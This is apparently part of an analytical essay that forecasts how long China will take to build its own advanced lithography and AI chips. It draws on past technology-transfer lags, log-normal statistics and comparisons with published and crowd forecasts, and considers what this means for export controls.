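The pattern suggests that early controls work better, but four cases are too few to prove it, and EUV machines are also by far the hardest of these products to make. Even if ASML had sold China dozens of EUV machines, China might still not have built a working one by now, but its engineers would have had years of practice using them.

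A government that acts early has to restrict technologies before it knows how important they will be, so it will restrict some that turn out not to matter. That leads to the long control lists and quarrels with allies that weakened COCOM. Domestic companies also lose sales that might have funded their next generation of products.

Late controls can still work on products that need continuing help. Hygon could keep using AMD's design without AMD's help, but a lithography machine needs spare parts and regular adjustment. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies (the pieces of silicon that go into AI chips) in 2026. They call for restrictions on servicing these machines, and for limits that apply to all of China instead of to named companies.

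A ban on servicing would probably hurt Chinese fabs less each year, as Chinese technicians gain experience and Chinese suppliers learn to make the parts. The fabs have also had time to prepare. In July 2024 the chief executives of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the machines and spare parts they had bought.

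## What forecast do the cases give?

The Chinese companies that learned to make trains, cars and telephone switches took about ten years, on average, to go from a foreign partnership to a product of their own design. With only three cases, a forecaster who wants to be right 80 percent of the time would have to give a range of 2 to 45 years for the next one. AI hardware differs from those products in ways that probably make parity harder to reach.

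### Why start from past cases?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people forecast badly because they ignore how similar efforts turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years, and saw no reason to think this team was any better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

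The members' guesses came from what Kahneman calls the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the plan. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which starts with a reference class. Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for construction projects, where forecasts of rail costs had missed by 45 percent on average. In his procedure, the forecaster places each new project in the distribution of past results.

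Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and admits that this is harder for unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of class "both art and science" and describes finding projects with valid data as the hardest part. Choosing a class for technology partnerships is hard because few have well-documented dates and no two industries are very alike.

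### The lags in one table

| Case | Start | Licensed production | Own design | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 2004 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years (cautious date) |
| Cars | 1984 | 10 years or more | 22 years | 30 years (near parity, early faults only) |
| Telephone switches | 1983 | 3 years | 8 years | 21 years or less |
| Airliners | 1985 | 2 years | 31 years | Not after 40 years |
| Airliner engines | 1985 | None | Not after 40 years | Not after 40 years |
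| Hygon's processors | 2016 | 2 years | 8 years (stronger claim) | Not after 10 years |

The calculation below is new. The closest published equivalent is AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which takes its lags from ASML's history instead of from partnerships.

The lags are easiest to work with as logarithms, because a lag can't be negative but can be very long, and because an increase from 5 to 10 years is more like one from 10 to 20 than one from 10 to 15. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the lags follow a log-normal distribution.

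The lags in the three main cases are 6, 22 and 8 years, and their natural logarithms are 1.792, 3.091 and 2.079. The logarithms average 2.321, which gives a geometric mean lag of e^2.321, or 10.2 years. This is the median forecast, with even odds of a longer or shorter lag.

The range for one new case comes from

range = e^(m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

- m is the average of the logarithms, 2.321.
- s is their standard deviation, 0.682.
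- n is the number of cases, 3.
- t is 1.886, a multiplier for 80 percent intervals that allows for how poorly three cases reveal the spread (from Student's t distribution with n − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom).

The part after the ± is 1.886 × 0.682 × 1.155, or 1.486, and e^1.486 is 4.42. Dividing 10.2 years by 4.42 gives 2.3 years, and multiplying 10.2 years by 4.42 gives 45 years. The middle half of the distribution runs from about 5 to 19 years.

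| Years since the partnership began | Chance of an own design by then |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 40 | 89% |

### Why three cases tell us so little

The range is wide partly because we have to estimate the spread as well as the middle. If we knew that the standard deviation was exactly 0.682, the range would shrink to between 4 and 28 years. More data wouldn't narrow it much further. Twenty cases with the same spread would still give a range of 4 to 26 years, because industries differ that much.

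The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and randomly drawn. But they all come from one country and one policy, and are well known partly for their success. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, and the middle of the forecast is probably too early.

The next table shows how far the answer moves when we change one choice at a time.

| Choice | Lags used (years) | Median | 80% range |
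|---|---|---|---|
| Three main cases | 6, 22, 8 | 10 | 2.3 to 45 |
| Count cars from the 1994 policy | 6, 12, 8 | 8 | 3.9 to 18 |
| Count trains from the 1988 prototype | 22, 22, 8 | 16 | 4.4 to 56 |
| Accept the weak claim for trains (2007) | 3, 22, 8 | 8 | 0.9 to 71 |
| Accept only the Fuxing as an own design | 12, 22, 8 | 13 | 4.2 to 39 |
| Add airliners | 6, 22, 8, 31 | 13 | 3.2 to 57 |
| Add airliners and Hygon | 6, 22, 8, 31, 8 | 12 | 3.6 to 41 |
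| Licensed production, five cases | 3, 10, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.1 to 9.8 |
| Parity, the three main cases | 12, 30, 21 | 20 | 7.2 to 54 |

The median time for a partner to produce its own design stays between 8 and 16 years, so "about a decade" is fairly robust. The ranges are much less stable. Starting the count for cars in 1994 gives a range that looks precise only because three numbers happen to lie close together.

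Choosing a milestone matters more than any other choice, since licensed production takes about 3 years and parity about 20.

In chipmaking, as with trains, the measured lag depends on the start date chosen. In July 2026 a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered China's first five immersion lithography machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Aishengna had absorbed teams from two older companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The lag was 24 years if counted from SMEE's founding in 2002, or 4 years if counted from Yuliangsheng's in 2022.

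### What to do with cases that haven't finished

China still has no airliner engine of its own in service. Its lag is more than 40 years, but nobody knows how much more. Statisticians call such a lag censored. It is easy to leave out because the formula above needs a number.

Leaving out the failures makes a forecast too fast and too confident, as Kahneman's curriculum teams show. Of those teams, 40 percent never finished. Suppose the rest finished at an even rate between year seven and year ten. A forecast based only on the teams that finished would give a new team a median of 8.5 years and a 100 percent chance of finishing by year ten. When all the teams are counted, the median is 9.5 years and the chance is 60 percent.

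The same thing happens with the partnerships. The median of 6, 8 and 22 years is 8. If we add an engine that takes more than 40 years, the median lies between 8 and 22, whenever the engine enters service. A log-normal curve fitted to the three known lags has a median of about 10 years. Adding the engine as a lag of more than 40 years, using a standard method for censored data, raises that median to about 16.

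No foreign partner ever taught China to make the engine's core, which is a good reason to exclude the engine from a forecast about a generous partnership. But no partner is teaching EUV lithography either, so the engine may be the most relevant case in the table for forecasting that technology.

Even this method assumes that everyone finishes eventually. A reader of the AI Futures Project forecast objected that its latest date was too early because China might never make the machines. A forecaster can allow for this by assigning some probability to "never", but three successes give no basis for estimating how much.

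### The leader doesn't wait

The lags to parity come mostly from products that improved more slowly than chips do. Suppose a follower is g years behind, and each year it makes as much progress as the leader makes in r years. After T years the leader has moved on by T and the follower by r × T, so the gap is g + T − r × T. The gap reaches zero when

T = g / (r − 1)

| Follower's speed (r) | Years to close a 5-year gap |
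|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 20 |
| 1 or less | Never |

A follower that moves 50 percent faster than the leader therefore needs ten years, not five, to close a five-year gap.

We can estimate r for SMIC from the dates when it and TSMC began volume production of each generation. In 2015 SMIC reached the point TSMC had reached in 2011, and in 2025 it reached roughly where TSMC had been in 2020. It covered nine years of TSMC's progress in ten years, so r was about 0.9. This estimate is on the high side, because SMIC's 5 nm-class process is less dense than TSMC's. If SMIC continued at that speed, its chips would keep improving but it would never catch up with TSMC.

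The speed could change in either direction. A company can copy less as it gets closer to the leader, so r will probably fall towards the end. But the leader may also slow down as transistors get harder to shrink. The formula can't predict either change, but a forecaster who uses it to predict parity by some date has to state how fast the follower must move.

### Every link has to work

A country that wants to make AI chips without foreign help needs logic, memory, packaging, machines and materials all at once. If three of these each have an independent 50 percent chance of being ready by some date, the chance that all three are ready is 12.5 percent. For that chance to be 50 percent, each would need about a 79 percent chance.

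Real links are not independent, because the same causes affect them all. Suppose conditions over the next decade are equally likely to be good, with plenty of money and foreign parts, or bad. Each link succeeds 80 percent of the time in good conditions and 20 percent of the time in bad ones. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three succeed is now

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26 percent

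If three links each have a 50 percent chance of holding and a single cause determines all of them, the chance that all three hold is 50 percent. If they share only some of their causes, the chance is between 12.5 percent, the figure for independent links, and 50 percent.

China's lithography supply chain also has gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that China's leading deep ultraviolet machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, has shown a light source for EUV machines and claims that 90 percent of it is Chinese. But it produces only 15 watts, compared with roughly 250 watts in ASML's first high-volume machines. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. The AI Futures Project says Chinese companies make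 less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings used with most deep ultraviolet machines in China, and have barely begun research on coatings for EUV.

A missing part of the supply chain matters only if the recipient can't import it. A Chinese machine with German lenses can print chips for as long as the lenses and spare parts last. The forecast date for chips "made in China" should therefore be earlier than the date for chips made with only Chinese inputs.

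### Adjusting for what is different about AI hardware

The outside view loses its advantage if the forecaster adjusts it freely. Kahneman's expert needed a specific reason to expect his team to do better than others, but couldn't name one. Some evidence supports four differences between AI hardware and the earlier cases.

| Factor | Effect on China's lag today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Absorptive capacity | Shorter, since Chinese chip companies have experienced designers and engineers | Moderate. The train patents and the falling lags in telecoms agree, but neither gives a number of years |
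| Tacit knowledge | Longer, especially in toolmaking and in raising yields | Strong that it matters, weak on how much |
| Partner's cooperation | Longer, since leading foreign companies now teach very little | Moderate. Jinhua's plant stalled without its toolmakers and its partner, but there are few such cases |
| Export controls | Longer where a product needs foreign supplies, unclear for learning | Mixed |

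Controls are a large part of why companies no longer cooperate, so a forecast that adds a full penalty for both controls and lost cooperation counts the same delay twice. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, also see little chance of new production partnerships. They put the chance that Nvidia will have AI chips made in China before 2033 at 8 percent, compared with 5 percent for AMD and 4 percent for Google.

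No study turns these factors into multipliers. Suppose we guess that better engineers cut the lag by 30 percent and missing partners add 50 percent. The median barely moves, from 10.2 years to 10.2 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 10.7. Even the 50 percent increase alone would be small compared with a range whose top is about 20 times its bottom. Arguments about individual factors therefore matter less than they seem, unless one of them shows that the reference class is wrong.

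A follower in lithography has some advantages that the leader did not. ASML tried liquid xenon in its EUV light source before it settled on droplets of tin, and a Chinese team can skip that step. But a Chinese team lacks the support that ASML got from its customers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML and tested its machines on real wafers, while Chinese fabs have avoided domestic machines whenever they could buy ASML's. SMEE built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but, according to the AI Futures Project, has never sold it commercially. Its engineers produced their own design but got little of the practice that usually follows.

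### Will AI tools shorten the lag?

Engineers copying a technology today can use AI tools that Sifang's and SAIC's engineers did not have. An EUV machine relies on millions of lines of code, and AI coding agents can already write and check software. The AI Futures Project expects that AI could also improve simulations, plan experiments and help engineers learn more from each result. But it does not measure any of these effects, and it calls their size a large source of uncertainty.

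Physical work limits how much AI can shorten the lag, because wafers still take months to pass through a fab. Suppose that 6 years of a 10-year lag are spent building equipment and waiting for tests, and AI makes the other 4 years of work four times faster. The lag then falls to 7 years. Even infinitely fast AI would leave a lag of 6 years, unless it also reduced the number of tests.

AI tools also help the leader. A follower moving at 1.5 times the leader's speed closes a five-year gap in ten years. If AI raises the follower's speed from 1.5 to 1.8 and the leader's from 1 to 1.5, the gap shrinks by 0.3 years a year, and closing it takes almost 17 years. The follower reaches its own design sooner, but it reaches parity later. If AI doubles both speeds, the follower reaches parity in half the time. So anyone who expects AI to shorten the lag to parity has to explain why AI won't help the leader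 more, particularly when the leader has more computing power to run it.

### A worked example: selling an EUV machine

The reference class can give odds for a specific event, such as a Chinese company putting an EUV machine on the market before 2033. According to the AI Futures Project, China's EUV work became serious around 2021, when Huawei partnered with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The deadline is 12 years after January 2021.

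In the distribution for the three main cases, 57.3 percent of lags are shorter than 12 years. But nearly six years have passed without a sale, which rules out the shortest 28 percent. The chance for the remaining time is

(57.3 − 28.0) / (100 − 28.0) = 41 percent

Counting from 2015, when China made EUV lithography a national goal, gives 37 percent. Including the airliner engine lowers the first figure to about 27 percent. With the 2021 start, the median date is 2035 and the 80 percent range is 2028 to 2085.

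A working prototype has existed since 2025, which raises the odds above the class average, but China has no willing teacher and can't yet make many of the parts, which lowers them. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of a first sale by the deadline at about one in three. Volume production with such machines will take longer. If a third of early sales led to volume production before the same deadline, the chance of volume production by then would be about 11 percent. These are judgements, and someone else could defend odds half or twice as large.

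### What other forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project uses different methods and gets later dates. Both of its methods estimate when China will reach large-scale commercial use. The industry method starts from the year China began and adds the time the world's toolmakers needed. The product method matches the best Chinese machine to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML needed from there.

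| Milestone | Industry method | Product method |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion machines make 7 nm chips | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines make 5 nm chips | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

The earliest EUV date, for example, comes from adding 12 years to the Chinese prototype of 2025, because ASML's demonstration machines of around 2008 led to 5 nm production in 2020. Like Kawasaki's forecast for trains, this bases the follower's timetable on the pioneer's. The article lists reasons why China could be faster or slower, but the table doesn't include them. The advantage of using ASML is that its machines are far more like what China is trying to build than trains are. Still, a single case could be unusual, while a larger group of less similar cases could be a poor guide to EUV. Neither approach makes EUV production likely this decade, and we can be somewhat more confident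 in that result because the two have different weaknesses.

UBS analysts are about as sceptical. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that they place Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004 and expect no viable alternative to EUV machines within ten years, though they expect China to make immersion machines in high volume within two to five. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In March 2026 he predicted entirely Chinese deep ultraviolet machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. He and the others could all be right, since ASML had such EUV machines for 13 years before anyone used them in commercial production.

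Crowds on forecasting websites have been much more optimistic. Grunewald and Phenicie wrote roughly 20 questions for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, and published them in December 2023. They chose questions with clear answers, each covering a different part of China's ability to make AI chips. The questions became Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament that runs until 2033. The table compares early odds with those from after more people had taken part.

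| Event | Earlier odds | Later odds |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-made immersion machine in volume production before 2028 | 80% | 37% |
| A Chinese process with over 150 million transistors per mm² by 2027 | 75% | 21% |
| Volume production in China at 5 nm or below before 2030 | 99% | 85% |
| The same at 3 nm or below | 90% | 75% |
| The same at 2 nm or below | 49% | 44% |
| A Chinese company markets an EUV machine before 2033 | 85% | 90% |
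| A Chinese fab uses EUV in volume production before 2033 | 87% | 87% |

The forecasters became much less confident about the events with the nearest deadlines but stayed just as confident about EUV, which is hard to justify. If immersion machines are taking longer than expected, EUV machines should take longer too, because they are much harder to build, unless the forecasters think China has moved its best engineers from immersion to EUV. Their 90 percent probability for an EUV machine on the market is also more than twice the 41 percent from the reference class.

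Wording explains part of the difference. A company can "market" a machine that no fab wants. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* doesn't require a Chinese machine, so ASML's would also count if the controls ended. A third question, about when China acquires domestic EUV technology, had an estimate of May 2027. A prototype might be enough under some readings of that question, but the estimate isn't a forecast of volume production under any reading.

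### How good is their record?

Few of these questions have answers yet. Most of the Metaculus questions with deadlines before 2026 concern revenue or shipments, which are weak measures of capability. One question was whether a Chinese company would market an immersion lithography machine by 2025, and the answer depends on whether letting SMIC try one counts as marketing it.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which also collects forecasts from the public, provides a better test. In late 2024, forecasters answering its question *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) gave a 37 percent chance that by the end of 2025 a Chinese organisation would make immersion machines able to process at least 140 wafers an hour. RAND had not published a resolution, but this almost certainly did not happen. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion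 deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A source said in July 2026 that the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

The Brier score, a common way to grade such a forecast, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The RAND crowd scores 0.37², or about 0.14, which is better than guessing but not impressive.

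The Metaculus question on transistor density closes on 1 January 2027. SMIC's newest process is much less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, so the answer is probably no. If so, the crowd's early forecast of 75 percent will score 0.56, and its later forecast of 21 percent will score 0.04. The same forecasters can therefore score very badly or very well depending on when we take their forecast. The later forecast scores better, but it came too late to be of much use to anyone planning several years ahead.

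RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* also compares a crowd with a panel of experts who discussed the question and revised their answers. The panel was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the same name (2026). The forecasts were for 2026 and 2030, so only those for 2026 could have been tested. A small advantage on so few questions could easily be luck.

An older RAND question, which asked how much of toolmakers' revenue came from China, did resolve. The crowd gave the correct range a 44 percent probability, more than any of the other four. But sales to China measure its purchases, and companies publish them every quarter, so they are much easier to forecast than what China's engineers will learn.

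Early forecasts for immersion machines and transistor density were too optimistic, and so was the confidence in China's 2015 lithography targets. Rumours of a Chinese EUV machine in mass production in 2026 also overstated the pace, and Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed them. The foreign executives who sold trains to China instead underestimated how fast it would progress. One difference is that China's train makers had willing teachers, so the executives' mistake is not enough reason to assume that experts also underestimate progress in chips.

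In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd also gave a 45 percent chance that, before 2030, China would make EUV machines able to process 90 wafers an hour. If we count from 2021 and treat the machines as China's own design, the three main cases imply a chance of about 25 percent, and most of those cases had far more help than China.

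### Is ten years too long to matter?

Many forecasters now expect AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers within a few years. If it arrives at the end of 2028, a partnership signed today would have a 9 percent chance of leading to the recipient producing its own design by then, based on the three main cases, and a much smaller chance of leading to parity. In that time, the chips each country already has or can make with its current factories and skills would matter most. New restrictions on sharing know-how would come too late to change much, but restrictions on chips, spare parts and servicing could still have an effect.

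If such AI arrives in the late 2030s instead, a partnership signed today has time to produce a competitor, and limits on sharing know-how matter much more. Which controls are worth having therefore depends partly on the forecast of AI progress, even though that forecast has little to do with how fast engineers learn from one another.

The hardware forecast in turn depends on how much of the engineering AI does. All the lags in the reference class come from a time when people did nearly all of it. If AI takes over much of that work in 2028, the distribution will still be a fair guide to the first few years, but beyond that it will reflect a way of learning that companies no longer use. A forecast of 2035 for the first sale of a Chinese EUV machine assumes either that AI doesn't take over this work or that the physical work keeps the pace close to what it was.
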